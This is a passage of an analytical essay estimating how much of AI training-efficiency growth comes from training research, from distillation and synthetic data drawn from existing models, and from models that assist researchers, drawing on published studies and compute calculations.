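The 3× a year estimated for 2012–2023 and the 10× that Ho now favours measure different things, so the increase may not be due to the capable models that developers can now use. The older figure is based on how well models predict text after pre-training, while the newer one relies mainly on benchmark scores and is meant to include post-training. Counting post-training could account for the whole increase. Anthropic once informally estimated the gain from post-training at 3× a year, without publishing its reasoning. If that were right, and if the two gains multiplied, pre-training and post-training together would give 9× a year without any acceleration in either.

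It is unclear whether the rate rose. With k estimated from all models, the newer data give about 3× a year, which is probably too low. The Epoch AI essay also lists a 2025 estimate of 3× by Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, with an interval from 2× to 40×. The widened interval for the older period runs up to 64×, so it includes 10×.

A fairer comparison would use the same measure in both periods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has such a measure for ability, but not for efficiency. Frontier ability rose by 0.35 units a year until about April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. Growth in training compute contributed to both figures. Tadepalli estimates that contribution at 0.27 units a year on the same scale. If it was the same in both periods, software contributed 0.08 units a year before the break and 0.42 after it. Dividing these by a k of 0.168 and exponentiating gives efficiency gains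 of about 1.6× a year before the break and 12× after it.

This rough calculation makes an acceleration plausible, but the evidence for a break in the trend is weak. When the researchers tested their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average. The change in the real data also fell just short of their threshold of a doubling.

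An acceleration in 2024 would not be evidence for access to trained models in particular. Developers began releasing reasoning models later that year, and they were spending heavily on training data made by people. Surge AI, which supplies such data, had revenue of over $1 billion by 2025. Developers also got better models for writing data and code during the same period. Each of these changes could have raised efficiency, and we can't separate their effects using only the date when an industry-wide trend accelerated.

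### What this means for a share

Even if the contribution of access to trained models were known exactly, its share of the total efficiency gain would remain very uncertain. Suppose a perfect experiment showed that access doubles the efficiency gain in a year. On the logarithmic scale, its share would be 30 per cent if the total gain is 10×. At the ends of Ho's interval, the share would be 100 per cent for 2× and 18 per cent for 50×.

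Starting from an estimate of research's contribution does not remove the need to know the total. If training research without access would have produced 3× a year, a total of 10× leaves a factor of 3.3 for access, or 52 per cent of the gain on a log scale. A total of 50× leaves a factor of about 17, or 72 per cent. A total of 2× would be less than research alone would have produced, so at least one of the estimates would have to be wrong.

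These calculations also assume that the part and the total cover the same abilities, period and stages of training. A saving measured on mathematics problems after post-training cannot be divided by a total for predicting text after pre-training. The compute behind any borrowed model outputs also has to be counted the same way in both, or the same saving could count towards access in one figure and be missing from the other.

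## Estimating what training research contributes without deployed models

Research made training more efficient even before language models could write useful code or reliable training text. Those gains did not depend on deployed models, so they are a starting point for estimating what research contributes on its own. For later methods, researchers can train small models from scratch on the same ordinary text, one with an old training recipe and one with a new one, and compare the compute each needs to reach the same performance. Neither model learns from another model's outputs, so distillation and synthetic data cannot explain the difference.

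Such comparisons give a lower bound for the direct effect of research, because they leave out methods that nobody has tested by retraining a model and savings that appear only in larger runs. Because they do not show how people found a method, they attribute its whole saving to research even if a coding model helped. Most of the methods tested this way are older than capable coding models, so this matters little for them.

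### Retraining old recipes

Gundlach and colleagues trained models using methods from 2012 to 2023, the period over which Ho and colleagues had estimated a total efficiency gain of about 22,000×. They started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They swapped one component at a time for an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text.

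Most of the changes brought small gains. Normalising signals before each layer's main operation instead of after it made training 1.87× more efficient. A newer way of encoding word order gave a 1.44× gain, a newer activation function 1.17×, and newer schedules for the size of training steps less than 1.05×. The gains reported in papers proposing such methods were usually larger than those measured in later comparisons, so adding up the published figures would overstate what research achieved.

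Replacing a 2012-era LSTM with the modern transformer cut the compute needed by 6.3× in total, measured at a loss that the transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP. Some changes are hard to test at this scale, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other papers: 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, 3× for better data sets and 1.6× for better tokenization. Multiplying all four factors gives about 60×, and 22,000× is more than 350 times larger.

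### Gains that grow with compute

Much of the gap closes if the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained a series of transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 11 million. At about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, the transformer's advantage had risen from 6.3× to 26×. They then fitted a curve to each type of network:

LSTM loss = 1.9 + a C^(−α)

transformer loss = 1.9 + b C^(−β)

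Here C is training compute, 1.9 is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and the other letters are fitted constants. The transformer's loss falls faster, so β is larger than α. Setting the two losses equal shows that an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(β/α) to match a transformer trained with C. The transformer's advantage therefore grows in proportion to C^(β/α − 1). The rise from 6.3× to 26× is about 2.6× for every tenfold increase in compute.

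The other scale-dependent innovation concerns how to divide compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and text should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues calculated from published formulas, without training any models, that this change saves 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the level they assign to 2023 based on a trend through notable models. At that level the switch to transformers saves 725× and everything else saves 2.6×, for a combined saving of about 6,930×. At 2 × 10^23 FLOP, their level for 2025, the combined saving is 21,400×, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 91 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale.

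These totals depend on extrapolating to the 2023 compute level, which is more than 400,000 times the compute at which the 26× advantage was measured. If each tenfold increase in compute raised the advantage 2-fold instead of 2.5-fold, the extrapolated gain would be 3.5 times smaller. A later revision of the paper raised the small-scale figures to 7.9× and 29× but halved the total for 2023 to 3,360×, with a range from 485× to 35,860× under different assumptions. The two scale-dependent changes' share was almost unchanged at 88 per cent.

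The LSTMs may also have had worse settings than the transformers, since few people have studied how to scale them. Turning off dropout, a common technique that randomly ignores parts of a network during training, cut one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. If similar improvements remain undiscovered, the transformer's advantage is smaller than measured.

Older results give the extrapolation some support. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) used the translation tests in the original transformer paper to estimate a saving of 20× to 50×. Those models used around 10^19 FLOP, a few hundred times more than the retrained ones. The extrapolated curve gives about 91× for 2017, so it is roughly right at that scale, though perhaps too high. Nobody has trained an LSTM with anywhere near the 2023 level of compute to check the rest of the curve.

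Sanderson and colleagues also tried to measure directly how efficiency gains depend on scale, using models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They tested two methods that they expected to help only at large scale. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, had a compute efficiency of 0.67× on the smaller model and 0.93× on the larger one, where 1× means no change. Sparse attention, in which the model relates each word to only some of the earlier ones, went from 0.52× to 0.96×. Both methods did better on the larger model, but neither saved compute at either size. Three methods that they expected to help equally at every scale had a combined compute efficiency of 3.5× on the smaller model but only 1.8× on the larger. Two model sizes are too few to establish either trend.

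*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), by a researcher who worked on the same study, suggests that scale-dependent methods account for perhaps 99 per cent of the historical gain. The difference from 91 per cent may come only from whether gains are compared as plain multiples or as logarithms. Multiplying the study's estimates for transformers, sparse attention and mixture-of-experts gives between about 670× and 3,850×, compared with 2.8× for the scale-independent methods. The first group therefore accounts for over 99 per cent of the gain in plain multiples and 86 to 89 per cent in logarithms. The transformer dominates both calculations, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

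### Why this gain belongs to neither side

Suppose training research had stopped in 2018 and laboratories had only trained ever larger transformers. The transformers' measured efficiency relative to LSTMs would still have risen every year. At a fixed level of performance, the transformer's compute saving is a one-time gain. It grows only when researchers measure it at higher performance, which laboratories reach by spending more on compute.

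The original research made this growth possible, but the growth in any later year comes from neither that year's research nor access to trained models. It should therefore be removed from the total before the rest is divided between them. If the total gain is 10× a year, with 1.6× from scaling and 2× from access, then on a logarithmic scale access accounts for 30 per cent of the total, but 38 per cent once scaling is removed.

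It is unclear how much to remove from published totals. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that Ho and colleagues had data on models of similar compute from different years. If methods had not improved, the later models should perform no better than the earlier ones, so the fitted equation could in principle separate the effect of better methods from that of larger runs. However, compute and date rise together too closely for a reliable answer.

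### The compute that research needs

Compute also affects efficiency through the experiments researchers can run. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) identified 36 pre-training methods used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute used for experiments in the paper that introduced each method. The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP and the Chinchilla study about 10^23. A quarter of the methods took almost no compute. Many of these were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so checking them didn't require a full training run.

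Among the rest, the compute used to develop each new method grew about 2.5-fold a year, or roughly a hundredfold over five years. Laboratories were therefore running much larger experiments while they were gaining access to better models, and these experiments could also explain any recent acceleration in efficiency.

Researchers disagree about how strongly experiment compute limits research. Barnett calculates that about half of the 36 methods could have been developed under a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, and concludes that such limits alone would be unlikely to slow progress dramatically. But this counts every method equally. The transformer took less compute to develop than many of the other methods and probably saved more than all of them together, though most of that saving appeared only in runs far larger than the original experiments. The compute figures also leave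 out failed experiments and later tests at scale, so laboratories used more than the figures show, though researchers under a limit would probably waste less.

Josephson thinks large experiments matter a great deal because the most valuable methods can look useless or even harmful in small ones. According to Josephson, Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, objects that people can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though fewer and fewer runs are truly at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, which would have been a vast amount of compute a few years ago. If he is right, a laboratory with excellent coding models but few chips would gain much less from those models than a laboratory that also had many chips.

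### What the retrained recipes leave out

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes divides progress into five categories: improvements to the core learning algorithm, methods that let models handle longer texts, optimisations for particular hardware, better data, and changes that he does not think can be expressed as efficiency gains, such as learning to reason. He estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, the core learning algorithm has improved by less than 10× since 2018. This is about 30 per cent a year, far below the usual estimates of total progress. He describes himself as far from an expert and wrote the post quickly.

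He checks his estimate against the cost of matching GPT-2. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. Seven years later nanochat, a small open training program by Andrej Karpathy, matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this might break down as follows:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
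|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Learning algorithm | 5× |
| Optimisations for hardware | 2.5× |
| Better data | 8× |

Without the two hardware factors, the compute efficiency gain is 5 × 8 = 40×, or about 1.7× a year. Data account for slightly more than half of that gain on a logarithmic scale. But the breakdown is a guess that fits the total of 600×. Nobody has retrained GPT-2 with each change in turn, and many other sets of four factors would give the same total.

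A commenter on the post objects that Gundlach and colleagues tested only six methods when the field has produced more than forty. The commenter lists fifteen that three recent Chinese models used, and puts the saving from one of them, the Muon optimiser, at about 2×. One of the study's authors replied that these methods are important but fall outside the study's period, which ended in mid-2023. The retrained recipes therefore provide little evidence about the years when developers have had the best models to help them. The list also doesn't separate training research from access to trained models, since it includes using a language model to rephrase training text.

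The same commenter noticed that Gopher, which DeepMind trained in 2021, needed about a tenth as much compute as two families of models from 2023 to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The commenter took this as evidence for large gains from better algorithms. Byrnes replied that Gopher was trained on 20 times more text from books. Either explanation could be right, because the models differed in both training methods and data.

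### Crossing recipes with data

Some people who train language models argue that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. They point out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Llama 2, an older model from Meta, yet performs far better. They attribute most of the difference to training text that matches the tasks used to test models. The obvious test is to train models with old and new recipes on both old and new data, using the same compute.

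Researchers estimated this contribution in 2026, using one public training recipe and one public data set to represent each stage between 2019 and 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's. The data sets ranged from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from the whole web. The researchers trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At the largest scale, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7.

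They concluded that the two gains were mostly independent, because the sum of a recipe effect and a data effect explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores. The compute savings overlap more than this suggests. Improving both together saved 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. If the savings were independent, they would multiply to 44×. Some of the difference may be noise, but data's share of the joint gain clearly depends on the order of counting. It is 92 per cent if data are counted first and 52 per cent if they are counted last. The average of the two, known as the Shapley value, is 72 per cent.

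The experiment probably understates both kinds of progress at the frontier. It was too small to show the full benefit of scale-dependent innovations, and it used the same method of splitting text into tokens throughout. However, filtering may matter less for large models, which can learn from mediocre text as well as good. The results also depend on which recipe and data set represent each stage. The Pile, a varied collection that includes patents and scientific papers, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests mostly used ordinary English prose.

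The main difficulty for the question of access is that "better data" can be prepared using trained models. For example, Hugging Face built FineWeb-Edu, the data set behind nanochat, by having Llama 3 score nearly half a million web pages for educational value, then training a small classifier to imitate the scores and filter the rest. The text in UltraFineWeb was also chosen using a trained classifier. Part of the 12.0× for data, and of the 8× in Byrnes's breakdown, may therefore come from inference access.

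The estimate depends on what developers would have done without deployed models. For FineWeb-Edu, people could have scored the sample of pages that Llama 3 scored. At a minute a page, this would have taken about 8,000 hours, or four to five years of one person's work, which a large laboratory could easily afford. If human scores had worked as well, the data set would have been more expensive to build, but training on it would have taken the same amount of compute. The small classifier would be harder to replace because people can't read the whole web. But it needs far less compute than a language model, and developers would still have it if the estimate excluded only large language models.

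### A floor for training research

Leaving out the gains from data gives four estimates that do not rely on model-selected text:

| Evidence | Period | Gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to modern transformer, measured at about 10^15 FLOP | 2012–2023 | 6.3× | 1.2× |
| All changes studied by Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 2012–2023 | 6,930× | 2.2× |
| GPT-2 recipe to OLMo 2 recipe, measured at 10^19 FLOP | 2019–2025 | 3.7× | 1.2× |
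| Byrnes's guess for the learning algorithm since GPT-2 | 2019–2026 | 5× | 1.3× |

The extrapolated figure is much higher than the others because it includes the growth in the transformer's advantage with scale. The other three suggest that research on recipes contributes at least about 1.2× to 1.3× a year. On a logarithmic scale, 1.25× would be 10 per cent of a total gain of 10× a year, or 20 per cent of a total gain of 3×.

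The remaining 80 or 90 per cent cannot all be credited to access, because it also includes the effects of scaling, data work by people, and training research that nobody has tested by retraining models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training rewards the successful attempts, may be the largest contribution that all four estimates leave out. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models, which depends heavily on reinforcement learning, was equivalent to about a 10× increase in pre-training compute, though reasoning models also need much more inference. The 10× gain is larger than the measured gain from six years of better training recipes.

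## Estimating the gain from training on other models' outputs

Better training recipes explain less than half of the yearly efficiency gain. Part of the rest comes from training on existing models' outputs, which may be probabilities, text or grades. The evidence suggests that this can cut a new model's training compute several-fold, not counting the compute used to train the existing model.

### How outputs save compute

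A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. In ordinary training, it is given only the token that actually came next. After "The capital of Australia is", most web pages continue with "Canberra" and a few incorrectly continue with "Sydney", so the model needs many pages to learn how likely each is. In distillation on output probabilities, an existing model (the teacher) provides its probabilities for all possible next tokens, and a new model (the student) is trained to match them, so the student gets information from one sentence that it would otherwise need many sentences to learn.

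For a single position in the text, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give the distillation loss as

L_KD = −τ² Σ p_T(a) log q_S(a)

The sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary. The teacher gives token a the probability p_T(a), the student gives it q_S(a), and the loss is smallest when the two agree everywhere. The temperature τ flattens both sets of probabilities when it is above 1, so that unlikely tokens count for more. Ordinary training uses the loss L_text = −log q_S(x), where x is the token that actually came next. A developer can mix the two:

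L = (1 − λ) L_text + λ L_KD

Busbridge and colleagues also include a term that keeps training stable. They set λ and τ to 1 in their main experiments, so their students learned from the teacher's probabilities alone.

Generated text carries less information per token than full probabilities, but the developer can choose what to ask for. Few web pages show every step of a hard mathematical argument, but a reasoning model will write them out on request. DeepSeek sampled several answers to each reasoning problem and kept only the correct ones (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). A student trained on these answers gets complete solutions that it would otherwise have to find by trial and error through reinforcement learning. In Alibaba's technical report on its Qwen3 models, distillation from a larger model gave a student with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) better results than reinforcement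 learning did, and took about a tenth of the chip time.

Models can also grade answers. DeepSeek had an earlier model, V3, compare pairs of answers four times each, with the order shuffled, and kept the 66,000 pairs for which V3's judgments clearly favored one answer. DeepSeek used these pairs to train another model to score R1's answers during reinforcement learning. Grades save training compute if they direct training towards better examples. But human grades might have worked just as well, both here and for the web pages that Llama 3 scored for FineWeb-Edu. A simple program could check much of R1's work in mathematics and code without any model.

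### Whose compute counts

DeepSeek used about 800,000 of R1's training examples to train smaller models from other companies, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training it takes about six. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and the student uses 32 billion. Alibaba had already trained the student on 18 trillion tokens. The costs are therefore roughly as follows:

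| Step | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pre-training Qwen2.5-32B | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Generating the examples with R1 | 3 × 10^20 |
| Training the student on them once | 8 × 10^20 |
| Training R1 | 4 × 10^24 |

Epoch AI estimated the figure for R1, and the others follow from the sizes of the models and data sets. Generating the examples and training on them add about 0.03 per cent to the compute used to train the student model. This is a lower bound, because DeepSeek discarded wrong answers and may have trained on the examples more than once. Even if it discarded nine answers for every one it kept, the increase would be only about 0.1 per cent. Including all the compute used to train R1 would more than double the student model's total.

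Busbridge and colleagues write the choice into their formula for the compute that distillation takes:

C = 3 F_S D_S + F_T (u D_S + 3 v D_T)

F_S and F_T are the compute needed to run the student and the teacher on one token, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens each trains on. Setting u to 1 includes the compute used to run the teacher, and setting v to 1 includes the compute used to train it. Both are 0 in the usual measure of compute efficiency.

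"Distillation Scaling Laws" compares distillation with ordinary training, using students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. When the teacher already existed, distillation did better up to a certain amount of compute, which was higher for larger students. When the teacher had to be trained for a single student and that compute was counted, ordinary training always did better. This suggests that distillation does not reduce the total compute needed to produce one good model from scratch. The saving comes from using a teacher that has already been trained, so it depends on access to one. The experiments measured how well models predict ordinary web text, so the result may not hold for reasoning, where a teacher can pass on solutions that a small student might never find by itself.

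A developer deciding how to train its next model can ignore the compute used to train the teacher, because that training is already done. A government estimating how much compute the world needs to reach some ability should count the teacher's compute once, however many students there are. If R1's training compute were divided equally among ten students, one share would add about 12 per cent to the training compute of Qwen2.5-32B.

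### How large the saving is

The gain from distillation is the compute it saves relative to ordinary training that reaches the same performance. Epoch AI notes in its essay on software progress that DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 3 per cent of the training compute. That is a saving of more than 30× relative to BERT, but a model trained in the ordinary way might also reach 97 per cent of BERT's performance with much less compute than BERT used. The example does not give that model's compute, so it does not show how much distillation saved.

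The models trained on R1's outputs raise the same difficulty. Anson Ho gives their scores in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The compute figures below assume that each model was pre-trained on 18 trillion tokens. AIME and MATH test competition mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
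| Student, 32 billion parameters | 3.5 × 10^24 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14 billion | 1.5 × 10^24 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7 billion | 8 × 10^23 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 1.6 × 10^23 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student took almost as much compute as R1 and did worse on all three tests, so it is not an example of matching R1 with less compute. A better comparison is between a distilled model and a larger model that reaches the same score without distillation. Using this comparison, Ho finds that distillation reduces the pre-training compute needed by several times on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH.

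He is suspicious of such a large difference between two tests. The training examples probably explain much of it. Mathematics and code made up over 90 per cent of the tokens DeepSeek generated, and other science and engineering subjects about 1 per cent. The saving on MATH therefore shows what distillation can do for a narrow skill the examples target, and would overstate the saving on a broad range of work.

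There is also evidence that the students could not easily have learned as much on their own. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek ran large-scale reinforcement learning directly on a 32-billion-parameter model and concluded that small models trained this way might not match distilled ones. This comparison shows an advantage for distillation but does not express it as an amount of training compute.

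For broader ability, Ho relies on two weaker pieces of evidence. The first is Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with one-sixth as many training tokens. Its developers used distillation alongside other improvements, so Ho treats the factor of six as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. This is right if the competing models were trained without distillation, but if they also used it, the comparison could understate the gain.

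His other evidence is OpenAI's "mini" models, which, judging by their speed, may have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time. But people may not notice the difference on easy questions, and the smaller models do worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge. A smaller model also takes less compute to train only if it is not trained on correspondingly more text.

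Ho concludes, with little confidence, that distillation can make training several times more compute-efficient across a broad set of abilities, but he doubts that the gain reaches tenfold. This seems fair, though the comparisons behind it measure different things, and none isolates the effect of distillation on broad ability. The amount of text required is unlikely to be much of an obstacle. The models distilled from R1 needed about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax, a Chinese developer that Anthropic has accused of unauthorised distillation, may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

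### An elevenfold gain between two Qwen models

Scher checked his estimate of the total efficiency gain against two of Alibaba's models. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and did better on most tests. That is an 11× gain, or about 46× a year at that rate. He chose the pair partly because both models were near the frontier of compute efficiency when they came out, so the gain may not be typical.

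The newer model's training relied a good deal on other models' outputs. According to Alibaba's technical report, a vision version of Qwen2.5 extracted text from documents, and another Qwen2.5 model cleaned it up. Qwen2.5 and its mathematics and coding versions then generated trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions with answers, and code for pre-training. In post-training, Qwen3-30B-A3B learned first from text written by larger Qwen3 models and then by matching those models' output probabilities.

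Distillation in post-training cannot explain the whole gain, because the two models were already about equally good after pre-training. Some of the gain comes from the newer model's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Steven Byrnes estimates the gain from such designs at 2× to 3× in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Applying his figure here would leave roughly 4× to 5× for everything else, including synthetic data, other new data and better training methods, which the comparison does not separate. Alibaba had also used Qwen2, the generation before the older model, to write some of the older model's training data, so the comparison has no baseline without access to trained models.

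The result also depends heavily on which teachers' training compute is counted. The largest Qwen3 model uses 22 billion parameters per token and trained on about 36 trillion tokens, which required about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If that model was the teacher and all of its training compute were added to the student's, the 11× gain would shrink to about 1.6×. Adding the compute used to train Qwen2.5-72B, if it wrote some of the pre-training text, would eliminate the gain.

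Even running the teacher may take a lot of compute in this case. Generating a trillion tokens with a 72-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 18 per cent of the student's training compute. Smaller models would have needed less, and Alibaba could use the same text for the whole Qwen3 family. Still, generating R1's examples took negligible compute, and the same is not true of synthetic data for pre-training, which can require a thousand times as much text.

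The newer model also reasons at length before it answers. It generated about 60 million tokens on the benchmarks in Scher's index, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Because it uses few parameters per token, it still needed only about a third as much inference compute. The newer model therefore saved training compute without using more inference compute, although reasoning at length probably accounts for part of its higher score.

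### Known abilities and new ones

Distillation needs a teacher that already has the ability, so it helps most just after an ability first appears, when followers gain a teacher that the leader did not have. Suppose distillation gives a one-time 3× gain in the first year and all other improvements give 3× every year. On a logarithmic scale, distillation accounts for half of the 9× gain after one year, but only a quarter of the 81× gain after three years. A better teacher might produce further gains later, but distillation's share would still depend on how long after the ability first appeared we measure it.

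A better teacher does not always produce a better student. In experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, improving the teacher eventually made some students worse, because the teacher's probabilities became too hard for them to imitate. The scores of R1's students suggest that small students are also limited in how much they can absorb. Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities.

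However, students can sometimes surpass their teachers, as Busbridge and colleagues found in some of their runs. A student may learn the general pattern without copying every error, particularly if it is larger than its teacher. This does not by itself raise the frontier, since ordinary training with enough compute would have matched the student.

A developer can also use a model's outputs to improve that same model, without a stronger model to copy. DeepSeek began with R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning from automatic checks, without worked solutions to imitate. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. DeepSeek then had R1-Zero solve thousands of problems, kept the readable and correct answers, and had people and V3 rewrite them as a starting point for R1. After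 more rounds of training, R1's rating in programming contests was 2029, against 1444 for R1-Zero, though its GPQA score was about four points lower. These rounds included reinforcement learning as well as training on selected outputs, so the improvement did not come from the outputs alone.

Larger models may also help produce frontier models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* raises the possibility that OpenAI partly distilled o3, one of the most capable models of its time, from GPT-4.5. If so, access to a trained model raised the highest capability OpenAI could reach, but only after it had paid to train a very large teacher. Meta trained some of its Llama 4 models alongside a much larger one that was still in training. The smaller models were trained on as much text as the larger one, and an outside developer could hardly arrange this through a paid interface. Both examples involve a company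 using its own models, so restricting public access would not have prevented either.

### Leaving distilled models out

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a 6× gain per year in its main analysis, which excludes models known to be distilled. The exclusion suits the paper's aim of relating ability to the compute used in the final training run, but Scher calls it unprincipled for measuring catch-up progress. Estimating distillation's contribution would require figures with and without these models, and a reliable way to tell which models are distilled.

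Including the distilled models lowers the estimate slightly, from 6× to about 5×. The results also hardly change among the models with the best software for their time, even though efficient distilled models should stand out there. The gain for these models rises from 8× to 9× when the LLaMA family is used to estimate how much ability improves with extra compute, and it stays at 4× with LLaMA 2 and at 30× with LLaMA 3.1.

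This is some evidence against the idea that openly distilled models drive the trend, but much weaker evidence that distillation matters little. Some models in the supposedly undistilled group probably had the same kind of help through undisclosed distillation and synthetic data, so comparing the two groups cannot measure distillation's full effect.

Distillation could also have a large effect without changing the yearly rate. If distilled models needed a quarter as much compute as others in both 2023 and 2025, efficiency would still grow equally fast in the two groups. The estimates are also too imprecise to detect even a substantial difference. With distilled models included, the 95 per cent interval for the change in software quality runs from 0.0 to 0.5 units a year, or a gain of 1× to about 22×. Including distilled models also changes the method slightly, because it adds the Qwen2.5 family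 to the data used to estimate the effect of compute.

In his essay on software progress for Epoch AI, Ho finds it puzzling that studies which try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find fast progress. Undisclosed distillation would help explain this, as would better data from people or scale-dependent innovations. There is not enough public information to test these explanations against each other.

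### Cheaper inference

Distillation may have reduced the compute needed to run models more than the compute needed to train them. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that it is the main reason the inference compute needed for a given quality has fallen about 3× a year. As the largest models improve, so do the small models distilled from them, which can soon do what previously required a large model.

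The 3× figure comes from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*. They collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and calculated the cost of running each model on a whole benchmark, which accounts for the extra tokens that reasoning models generate. Among the models with the best performance for their price, the cost of a given score fell 5× to 10× a year. To remove the effect of competition on profit margins, they looked only at models with downloadable weights, which many companies can offer. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left about 3× a year.

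Gundlach and colleagues call this remainder algorithmic progress, a category that includes distillation, better data and mixture-of-experts designs. They did not measure how much each contributed. On GPQA, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with only 1.7 for the lowest range. Byrnes's explanation fits this pattern, because the newest abilities are the ones that small models have only just acquired from large ones. Gundlach and colleagues suggest both distillation and mixture-of-experts designs as possible causes. Training a small model on far more text than usual can also make it more capable, without a teacher model. Byrnes's claim is therefore plausible, but nobody has tested it against these alternatives.

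A fall in inference costs doesn't show how much distillation saves in training. Halving a model's parameters and doubling its training text halves the cost of running it but leaves the cost of training it unchanged. Tadepalli points out that the rate of progress in inference, 3.22× a year on GPQA, is close to the 3× estimated for pre-training. Byrnes thinks this is a coincidence and that the two figures have different causes. If he is right, distillation could account for most of the fall in inference costs but only a small part of the gain in training efficiency.

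## Estimating the gain from using models as research workers

Existing models can also reduce the training compute of later ones by helping people find better methods sooner, even if they supply none of the training data. This effect is harder to measure than distillation because researchers can train one student with a teacher and another without, but they can't repeat a year of a laboratory's work without its coding tools. Most studies therefore measure earlier steps, such as how much code people write or how quickly they finish a task. In a direct test on one small training problem, the best AI agent working alone made training about 1.5 per cent faster.

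### From faster coding to less training compute

A coding model lets an engineer write code faster, which lets the team run more experiments. More experiments lead to more findings, some of which reduce the compute needed to train a model to a given ability. Each step may pass on only part of the gain from the step before.

Suppose that coding takes 40 per cent of a research project's time and that a model makes it three times faster. The project then takes

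0.6 + 0.4 / 3 = 0.73

of its original time, so it runs about 1.36 times faster. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would run only 1.67 times faster, because the other 60 per cent would take as long as before.

This assumes the laboratory has enough chips to run experiments at the new pace. Even if it does not, a model could help by catching a bug before it ruins a run or by suggesting a better experiment.

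Progress may also grow more slowly than the number of projects, because researchers tend to try their most promising ideas first and separate teams may find the same thing. Suppose a laboratory would have raised efficiency 3× in a year without AI tools. If 1.36 times as many projects produced 1.36 times as much progress on a logarithmic scale, the gain would be 3^1.36, or about 4.5×, and the tools would contribute a factor of 1.5. If progress grew only with the square root of the number of projects, the gain would be 3.6× and the tools would contribute a factor of 1.2.

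The findings then have to reach a trained model. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calls the fraction of a potential gain that remains after the whole development process "operational closure". Slow human review or limited capacity for experiments can reduce this fraction. Burtsev's model also includes a delay before the gain appears in a successor, so this year's efficiency gain may partly reflect help from last year's tools.

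AI tools may also improve only one part of training. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary steps. If each step uses half of the total compute and AI tools cut the compute for one of them by a factor of ten, the total falls by a factor of only 1.8. They expect the tools to help most where people can check an improvement with few resources, as with faster inference, and less with new architectures, which take more resources to test.

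### Measures of activity

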